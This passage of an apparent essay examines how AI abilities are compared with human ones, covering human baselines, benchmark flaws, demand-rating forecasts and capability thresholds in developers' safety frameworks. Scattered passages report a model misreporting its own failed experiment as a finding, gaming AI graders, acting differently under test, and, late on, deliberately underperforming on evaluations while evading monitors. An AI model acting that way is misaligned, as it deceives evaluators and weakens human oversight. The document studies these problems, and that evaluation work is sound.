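If the system raises its third score from 20 to 61, it leads the person on every ability and comes out ahead overall under any set of positive weights. Its overall lead is a weighted average of its leads on the three abilities, which are 35, 30 and 1, so the overall lead must be positive. The same is true if some of the leads are zero, as long as at least one is positive and none is negative. This is called dominance, and a profile claim is a claim of dominance.

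If an AI system is ahead of humans on every ability, it ranks higher overall however the abilities are weighted, but its overall lead could be anything between 1 and 35, depending on the weights. If it is behind on even one ability, giving that ability enough weight reverses the order.

A claim of dominance compares memory only with memory and reasoning only with reasoning, so it doesn't require a common unit for the two. But the memory test still has to measure the same ability in the person and the system.

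Whether the system dominates also depends on which abilities are listed. If we add a fourth ability on which the person scores 60 and the system 50, the system no longer dominates. Splitting one ability into two can have the same effect. The system's 61 might be the average of 82 on one half of the test and 40 on the other. If the person scored 60 on both halves, listing the halves separately would end the system's dominance, although neither's performance had changed.

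If the list of abilities is detailed enough, a single mistake about a strawberry could prevent dominance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. That may be true for a list of thousands of narrow tasks but false for one like Google DeepMind's list of ten broad faculties.

Longer lists of abilities also make dominance harder to establish. If evaluators are 95% sure that a system is ahead on each of ten abilities, and their errors are independent, they can be only about 60% sure that it is ahead on all ten.

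Several kinds of claim don't need a single scale of intelligence. A task claim doesn't need a shared scale for even one ability. For example, the chatbots got more chemistry answers right than the students did, and that is true whatever the questions measure. A domain claim is fairly safe if the system wins on nearly every kind of task in the field, because changing the mix of tasks would then make little difference. A profile claim needs a shared scale for each ability but no way to combine them. A scalar claim also needs a way to combine them, unless the system is at least as good as people on every ability and better on some, and the claim is only about which ranks higher.

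### Whether AI systems should take human tests

In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) criticize the use of IQ tests, exams and personality questionnaires on language models. They compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but the number would not be a pulse. Psychologists develop such tests by trying out questions on a particular population and keeping those that work. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody should assume the questions work for a different population, which may not even have the trait being tested.

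Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with a questionnaire item about being inventive, meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so it explained only 6%. GPT-4 is an old model, and repeated runs of one model may not be comparable to different people. They admit that researchers have not settled whether to treat a model as an individual or a population.

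They also object that many comparisons are almost certain to find humans and AI systems similar. Average human answers on a personality questionnaire often fall near the middle of the scale. A program that gives the same answer to every question can also score near the middle, because about half of the statements are scored in reverse. A similar average is therefore poor evidence of a similar personality.

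Sühr and colleagues recommend new tests based on traits that distinguish AI systems from one another. Researchers have some advantages here because they can change a model's training or the order of the answers and observe the effects. But a test designed for machines couldn't show that a machine is superhuman unless people took it too. Researchers would then face the question of invariance again, this time checking whether a test designed for machines measures the same thing in people.

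Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would keep people as the reference but replace the usual small samples with an estimate for the whole world. They grade a question by the share of people who could answer it:

level = −log(share of people who succeed).

With logarithms to base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. This scale has been compared to using the average human foot as a unit of length. The unit comes from people, but we can use it to measure a table. The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that human units are circular or unfair. It doesn't show that the scale is invariant, because a foot is the same length whether we measure a person or a table, whereas a question may not be equally hard for a person and a machine.

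The scale also has an upper limit of about 9.9, the level of a question that only one of the world's about 8 billion people could answer. A question that nobody could answer would have no level, since zero has no logarithm.

Nobody can test a representative sample of the world on every question, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate everyone's results from those of a smaller group. They checked the method on tests where they already knew the full results. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the estimates were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the average error was 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated at about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results. The smaller groups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the ranking of questions worse.

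These two positions are closer than the subtitle "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests" suggests. Sühr and colleagues would accept a human test if researchers showed that it works for machines. Romero and colleagues agree that a single human average is often misleading. For now, the safest use of a human test is to report which questions humans and AI systems can each answer, without assuming that the total score measures the same trait in both.

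### Errors in the answer key

Human baselines can mislead even when nobody makes claims about an underlying ability. In January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, just half a point above the human baseline of 89.8. People reported this as a machine surpassing humans at understanding language, though the model could do little that we now expect of a chatbot.

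"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the 2020 paper that introduced the MMLU benchmark, gives two very different human scores. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge got 34.5%. The paper estimates that experts would get about 89.8%, based partly on results from real exams and partly on educated guesses. Whether a model that scored 60% was far above or far below human level therefore depended on which group it was compared with.

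Some of the answers in MMLU's answer key were wrong. In 2024 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

Such errors can reverse the ranking of two test-takers. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on six. An expert who answers every question correctly scores 94. A model answers 92 of the other 94 questions correctly and gives the key's wrong answer to four of the six, perhaps because it saw them in training. The model scores 96, two points more than the expert, despite getting at least six questions wrong.

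SuperGLUE and MMLU have long been too easy for leading models, so these results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. But newer benchmarks can have the same faults, and a small error rate matters more when the best scores are close to 100%.

### Which people, and under what conditions

Some human baselines still come from very few people. *TASE* (2025), a three-language benchmark, describes a "gold-standard" human baseline from three university-educated adults per language. If people's scores on such a test had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would extend about 25 points in each direction with three people, but only about one point with 300.

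A large human sample can still cover a narrow group. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) uses a baseline from 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, with six students answering each of 1,737 questions. The sample's size makes a comparison with those students much more reliable, but a model that beats them may not beat experienced psychiatrists.

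Test conditions can matter as much as the sample. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks with questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part, and only one stated a time limit. Readers of most of these reports cannot tell whether the studies were careful.

Kang and colleagues then tested people on 960 of these questions. Participants got 67% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds, about a twelfth of a second, and read the question only afterwards. The same participants got 81% right on other questions, which they read before looking at the image for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models tested, 13 scored higher than people did after the brief view, but six scored higher than people did with unlimited viewing time.

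The fair comparison depends on the claim. Giving people only a glimpse might be right for testing a claim about spotting a hazard on the road, while unlimited time would be better for a claim about reading an X-ray. Kang and colleagues recommend a standard for benchmarks in which people see the question first and set their own pace.

Even this does not show the best that people can do. On V*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants got only 61% in the most favourable condition. The studies used different sets of questions and answer formats, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Kang and colleagues' participants also couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. A model that beat them might have had access to more detail without understanding the image better.

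Researchers now have clearer standards, including the protocol by Burnell and colleagues. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

Judging by Kang and colleagues' audit of the benchmarks in a widely used testing toolkit as of January 2026, practice has not caught up, at least for questions about images. STREAM also lets developers omit a human baseline if they explain why and give another way to interpret the result, such as earlier models' scores. Comparing a new model with earlier ones can show that it has improved, but not that it is superhuman.

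## How well test results predict performance outside the test

A model that outscores 300 medical students on psychiatry questions can answer such questions, but a hospital would want to know how well it would do with patients. Most people who use test scores want to make this kind of prediction, and whether they need a mechanistic theory depends partly on how well they can predict from the scores alone.

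If scores predict performance on new tasks, people who define intelligence by behaviour and people who rely on a theory of abilities both have most of what they need in practice. The case for a mechanistic theory is stronger if predictions fail in ways that only knowledge of a system's internal workings could have revealed. A failed prediction alone doesn't strengthen that case, because a better test might also have revealed the problem, as one did with BERT's reliance on the word "not".

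Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish generalization, which is predicting performance on new questions of the same kind, from extrapolation, which is predicting performance on other kinds of task. Generalization doesn't require a theory of intelligence, only a large random sample of questions of that kind that played no part in building the model. If a model gets 80% of 400 such questions right, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, however the model works. Extrapolation has no such formula, because results on one kind of task don't guarantee similar results on another.

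### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called ADeLe, which is meant to make extrapolation possible by rating every question on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long it would take a fully competent person. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three examples for every level.

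In a well-known puzzle from child psychology, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

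Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks because the task required 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the agreed levels.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by plotting its success rate at each level of demand, using only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. They fit an S-shaped curve and define the model's ability as the level at which its chance of success is 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 on the scale for knowledge of natural science. A model's abilities on all 18 scales form its ability profile. In a simplified example with four scales, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail at a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the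 second scale and the system's ability there is only 2.

A model's ability on these scales is more stable than its test score. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If the test had contained 500 copies of each of the hardest ones, Llama would have scored below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Unlike the results of factor analysis, a model's ability on these scales also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

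The scales are less reliable at the top. Some models have estimated abilities above 5, where there are no separate levels, so these estimates come from extending the curve. Zhou and colleagues fix the curve's far end by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumed point half the weight in the fit. Adding higher levels would help only if someone could rate the questions reliably, which may be hard for problems that no person can solve.

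### How accurate the forecasts are

For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of 15 language models, using the ratings and that model's record of right and wrong answers. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a task's demand for logical reasoning is above 3.

The strongest of these models, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success would be right 84% of the time without reading the questions. To avoid rewarding this, Zhou and colleagues used a measure called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect forecasts give 1.

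The forests averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when Zhou and colleagues left whole tasks out of the training, and 0.75 when they left out whole benchmarks. A language model that they trained to forecast directly from the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours for each model, compared with 4 seconds for a forest.

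These results are good evidence that a theory of abilities can support predictions without a mechanism. The forecasts are still often wrong. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one question a model answered correctly and one it failed, the forecast rates the failed question as the likelier success about a quarter of the time. Forecasts got worse on new benchmarks mainly for the reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the benchmarks cover. They expect that filling those gaps would make forecasts as good for new benchmarks as for familiar tasks, but they have not yet shown this. All 20 benchmarks consist of written questions, so a new benchmark in this study is much more like the old ones than a job would be.

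Accurate forecasts don't show that the scales have equal steps, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as ratio scales. A random forest uses only the order of the levels, so it could forecast just as well if the steps were unequal.

Borsboom would instead object that the ratings describe what a fully competent solver needs, while a model may succeed in some other way. The rating for guessing is supposed to cover obvious cues, but the cue that BERT used was not obvious until Niven and Kao looked for it. A rater who missed it would have rated those questions as demanding reasoning, and BERT's profile would have shown an ability that BERT lacked. The forecasts would then have held for similar questions only while the cue was present.

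Other researchers have begun to use the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to train predictors that estimate risk before a model answers and to study when and why other signs of reliability fail.

### Testing models on a research organization's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its employees' work, which is much less like a benchmark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design and research planning. Graders used a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. If a model met all of them, Epoch AI could hand the task over to it. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

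A model can score 65% on a task and still produce useless work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An experiment with this mistake could still meet most of the task's requirements. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

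In November, Hong reported results for six recent models, again graded by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

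No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. It had already dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch AI removes each task once a model can do it, models will always fail most of the remaining tasks.

The 17-point gap shows that two models with nearly the same index score can differ a lot at this kind of work. It is weaker evidence about how well the index predicts performance across a wider range of models. The index might still correctly predict that both models will do far better than one from 2023, just as height is a good guide to who becomes a professional basketball player but a poor guide to which of two professionals is better. To test this, Epoch AI would have to give the same tasks to many models, including weak ones. With only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 between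 index scores and work scores would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. If there are 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a gap of 17 points would run from about 4 to 30. Another employer's tasks could give a different result.

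GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on another set of professional tasks, reported by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, which they chose because they expect advanced AI to matter most there. But they found Astra weak at software engineering, as Lee did with its predecessor. So the ranking of the two best models depends on which work the testers choose, even when all of it is realistic.

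Part of the explanation may be how clearly a task is specified. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He also finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but Hong's study gives another reason to be cautious about AI graders, because the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

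Results from larger studies of professional work differ even more. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic tasks from many occupations. The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects, and human judges compare each result with one by a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, as of July 2026, a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, produced work at least as good as the professional's on only 6.3% of projects, while the best model, Fable 5, did so on 15.8%. The GDPval result was therefore a poor guide to whether models could replace freelancers.

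Epoch AI also cites AI's limited economic effects as a sign that GDPval misses something. This evidence is weaker, because companies can take years to reorganize their work around a new technology, even if it works as well in practice as it does on tests.

### What can spoil a prediction

A model may have seen the test questions in training, which could inflate its score. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the model has memorized the answers to 60. It gets those right and half of the other 140, for a total of 130, or 65%. On new questions of the same kind, it would get only 50%.

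A score can mislead even if nobody trained the model on the answers. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each able to answer 80% of a certain kind of question, and tests them all on the same 400 questions. Chance alone moves each score by about 2 points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be nearly 84%, and a developer who publishes only that score will overstate what the model can do.

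Burnell and colleagues recommend private questions partly because many of the best existing benchmarks are fully public. ADeLe's rating of how unusual a question is should also help, since unusual questions are less likely to be in a model's training data, but the rating is only a guess about what that data contained. New questions are a better check, and using them doesn't require understanding how the model works internally.

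Test scores also depend on tools and elicitation. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 4.17% to 15.8%, but the newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models. Running the old model with the new scaffolding would separate the two effects, at least roughly. For someone deciding whether to use a system, it matters more that a forecast applies only to the system the evaluators tested. A company with worse tools may get worse results, and later users may get better results by building better tools.

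Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the cognitive ability tests in their own framework can help explain why a system fails but cannot replace testing it from start to finish on the work a company wants it to do. Even the results of that testing can go out of date. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI systems change with further training, sometimes in ways that nobody can observe directly, so a repeated measurement may not be of quite the same thing.

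Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which would make its results a poor guide to its performance in ordinary use, even if the tasks are realistic.

### Forecasts from internal activity

Researchers can also forecast success from activity inside the model. They usually train a probe, a simple statistical model that learns which patterns of activity tend to come before right and wrong answers. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Cencerrado and colleagues recorded the activity of several language models after each had read a question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on trivia questions predicted success on other factual questions better than the model's stated confidence or forecasts made without access to its internals, but they generalized poorly to mathematics. Hadas Orgad and colleagues found a similar limit in *LLMs Know More Than They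 Show* (2024), where probes trained to detect errors on one kind of task often failed on another.

Looking inside a model can therefore improve a forecast, but extrapolation is still difficult. To compare this method fairly with ADeLe, researchers would have to test both on the same models and leave the same benchmarks out of the training. They could also combine the two, since ADeLe describes the question and the other method describes the model's response to it.

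A successful probe shows that some internal pattern goes with errors but not why, so it isn't a mechanistic theory and gives little guidance about when the pattern will stop being a reliable sign. Similarly, a driver may learn that a certain rattle comes before a breakdown without knowing what causes either. The driver's forecasts may be excellent for that car but useless for a different kind.

Knowing a system's mechanism has a clearer advantage over testing when failures are rare. If a system passes 3,000 random questions without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million questions. Rating the questions by their demands may not help either. A rater would probably give 77778 + 22222 the same levels as any other five-digit sum, but knowing how the small addition model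 carried digits was enough to predict that it would fail on this one. Researchers understand too little of what happens inside large models to find most rare failures this way, so for now evaluators depend mainly on testing.

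## Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

Companies now use some test results to decide whether to release a model. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. To set one, a developer describes a dangerous task that a model might be able to do, decides what would count as evidence that it can, and states which safeguards must then be in place. For example, a company could promise that once a model can give a chemistry student real help with making a weapon, the company will block such requests and guard the model's files more closely against theft.

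Safeguards cost money and get in the way of honest users, so developers don't want them on models that are too weak to do harm. But safeguards added only after the first attack come too late. A capability threshold is meant to mark the point at which a model needs them.

### Outcomes instead of intelligence

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of this kind. The other two cover AI systems that could carry out sabotage leading to a catastrophe, and systems that could automate research in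 fields such as energy, weapons and AI.

A company can apply these thresholds without measuring intelligence. The weapons thresholds concern what people could do with the model that they could not do without it. A model that knows less than any professional chemist might still meet the first one, because people who don't know a chemist can use it at any time. A chess program could beat every grandmaster without coming close to meeting any of the four thresholds. The sabotage threshold also depends on how much access a system has and how much people rely on it, so a company could cross it by giving more responsibility to a model it already has.

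Other developers also name outcomes in their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers.

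The thresholds for AI research come closest to a claim about general intelligence, since research draws on many abilities. Each of the three companies sets two conditions, and meeting either one is enough to reach the threshold.

| Developer | Doing researchers' work | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | AI progress doubles, for reasons that probably relate to automation |
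| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Use of the model makes progress substantially faster than in the past |
| OpenAI (April 2025, Critical level) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Only OpenAI uses the word "superhuman". Replacing a company's researchers is a demanding condition, but it compares AI with a specific group of people doing specific jobs.

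### What it means for progress to double

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. If developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, effective computing power grows 3 × 3, or 9-fold, a year. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years into one, so the yearly growth becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. Effective computing power then doubles about every 1.9 months instead of every 3.8 months.

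Doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. If researchers write code twice as fast but wait just as long for their experiments to finish, progress will be less than twice as fast. An earlier version of the policy described compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic (2026) reworded it in April because readers could take it to mean doubling productivity.

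The threshold concerns the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole, so checking it requires a scale with meaningful intervals. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, going from 14 points a year to 28 would be a doubling. But the relabelling that turned abilities of 0, 1 and 2 into 1, 2.7 and 7.4, without changing any prediction, would turn two years of steady progress into a speed-up by a factor of 2.7. Whether the rate of progress has doubled therefore depends partly on which scale is used, and that choice is a convention. A company can at least choose the scale before it sees the results, and keep to it.

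The threshold also needs a baseline. Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would have expected without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It then has to judge whether automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, or whether the company just hired more people and bought more chips. A theory of what drives AI progress might answer that question, but a theory of intelligence would not.

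METR spent part of 2026 studying the question at Anthropic, with access to unpublished data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range extends well to either side of 2, we can't tell from the estimate whether the rate of progress has doubled.

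People who looked at the same evidence disagreed. In August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate a factor of 1.97, which is too close to 2 for anyone to measure the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the public version and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

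On 9 November, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it said in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Although outsiders can read the threshold's definition, they can't easily check whether Anthropic has met it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

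### A superhuman research scientist

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is meant to cover fully automated AI research. OpenAI treats a superhuman research-scientist agent as a leading indicator, a sign that comes before the effects.

The obvious objection is that nobody can measure this, because the phrase names a domain without specifying the tasks or which scientists the agent has to beat. An agent might run experiments better than every member of staff and still choose worse research questions than a good doctoral student.

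OpenAI could test whether an agent meets the threshold by giving the agent and a group of OpenAI scientists the same research questions, the same computing power and three months to work. Experts would then judge the results without knowing who produced them. This test would need no theory of how the agent works, but it would be slow, and 20 such projects would cost a great deal and give only a rough answer. The value of a research idea may also take years to become clear. So the objection seems right about the threshold as written, but it doesn't rule out a measurable version.

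OpenAI's other condition is based on results and doesn't use the word "superhuman". The company reaches the Critical level if a generational improvement, such as the one from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, or about four weeks, and this pace continues for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the lag could be serious. If the faster pace must last four months before it counts, OpenAI will have made as much progress as it would have in 20 months at the 2024 rate by the time it concludes that the threshold has been met.

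### How OpenAI judged Astra

The thresholds for cybersecurity are easier to test, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to apply one. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold by a model's behaviour. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find unknown security flaws of every severity and turn them into working attacks on many important, well-protected real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

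On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an autonomous agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to receive that designation.

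Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the threshold concerns flaws that nobody knows about, whereas the flaws in the test were public and descriptions of them may have been in Astra's training data. A perfect score also does not show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test.

Because of the concern about contamination, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less output. With only 20 items, the margin of error for a model that solved half of them would be about 22 percentage points either way, but OpenAI did not need a precise rate. During the test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

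Experts also tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that were both well protected. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This is the most convincing part of the evidence because, as with the AI proofs of open conjectures, the model could not have memorized the answers and nobody had to explain how it found them. OpenAI's benchmark results come from a version of Astra with access to its advanced security abilities, not the default version that most customers use. That is the right version to test because a threshold is about what a model can do, and its safeguards might fail.

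OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because its threshold requires attacks on many systems and the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. Generalizing from these two targets to many is fairly safe, since both are products that skilled people have spent years trying to protect. OpenAI had little reason to wait for tests on a dozen more targets, even if a strict reading of the threshold could call for them, because it would have been working with a dangerous model in the meantime.

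### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge so easily that the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high.

A quick test consists of questions, so it misses some of the problems that would come up during the months of practical work needed to make a weapon. A more realistic study could give harmless laboratory tasks to two groups of beginners, only one of which has the model, and compare their results. Such a study takes so long that the company will probably have a newer model by the end of it.

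With Astra, OpenAI could try the dangerous act itself on its own machines and then report the flaws to the people who could fix them. Nobody can responsibly do the same with a biological weapon, so evaluators have to use substitutes, and their conclusion depends on how well those substitutes represent the real act. This is the validity problem again, and evaluators can't solve it by checking their predictions against real cases.

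### One success and sixty failures

If a model does something once, without help and without having seen the answer, then it can do it. Failures are harder to interpret.

Suppose evaluators give a model 60 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true chance of success is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰.

This is 5% when *p* is about 0.049, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than about 5% of the time.

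A tool that fails 95% of the time would be useless to most businesses but may still be useful to an attacker. If a model's true success rate is 3%, it has a 16% chance of failing all 60 attempts in a test and appearing harmless. Yet someone who can try 100 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The acceptable success rate therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and whether failed attempts get the attacker caught.

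The 5% limit also applies only to the tasks and elicitation methods that the evaluators used. If they left out a tool that the model needed, even 6,000 failures would not show what the model could do with it. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. The attempts have to be independent too. If a mistake in the instructions made success impossible, 60 failures would provide no more evidence than one.

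A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Although the tests do not show that Astra does this on its own, they mean that repeated failures are weaker evidence of inability for a model like Astra than for one that could not hide its abilities.

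The same asymmetry affects tests of whether a model behaves safely. One serious violation shows that a model can commit one, but a test that finds no violations covers only the situations it included. A week after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to the system card to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Ruling out that a model has crossed a capability threshold gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold in force at the time, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The decision is simple when a model fails even the easy tasks, but once it passes all but a few, the decision depends entirely on those few.

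### What each position would add

Someone who defines abilities by behaviour would want the company to set the tasks, tools, number of attempts and pass mark before testing. The company then can't decide after a bad result that the test was unfair, and outsiders can repeat the procedure. But a strict operationalist would struggle to explain why contamination worried OpenAI.

A latent variable model can use results on easier tasks to estimate an AI model's chance of success on a task it has always failed. Suppose the AI model succeeds at half the tasks with a difficulty of 0, and the dangerous task has a difficulty of 6. With a slope of 1, the item response formula gives a chance of 1 / (1 + *e*⁶), or about 0.25%, whereas 60 failures could only establish an upper limit of about 5%. If ability rises by 3 units a year, the formula predicts that the chance will reach 50% in two years. But the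 low figure comes from extending a curve well beyond the tasks on which the AI model sometimes succeeds. If the dangerous task depends on one skill that AI models acquire suddenly, the curve will not predict the sudden rise in success.

With a theory of abilities, evaluators can check whether a model lacks an ability that a dangerous task requires. If making a weapon requires planning at level 4 on a scale like those of Zhou and colleagues, and the model only reaches level 2, the evaluators have a reason to expect failure as well as a record of it. They would also know to check the next model's planning ability. However, the user may supply the ability the model lacks. A person who plans well but knows no chemistry could work with a model that knows chemistry but plans poorly, so evaluators have to consider the combined abilities of the user and the model.

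Someone who wants a mechanism would ask why the model failed. Evidence from inside the network might distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that is hiding it, which failures alone cannot do, however many there are. Signs of deliberate underperformance would be enough to discard the failures as evidence, just as one fact about the word "not" discredited BERT's score. Finding no such signs would only modestly support the claim that the model lacks the ability, because current methods explain too little of a large model. A company that wants to rule out a capability today therefore has to combine several incomplete arguments, and it is least able to provide the mechanistic one.

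### Acting before the answer is clear

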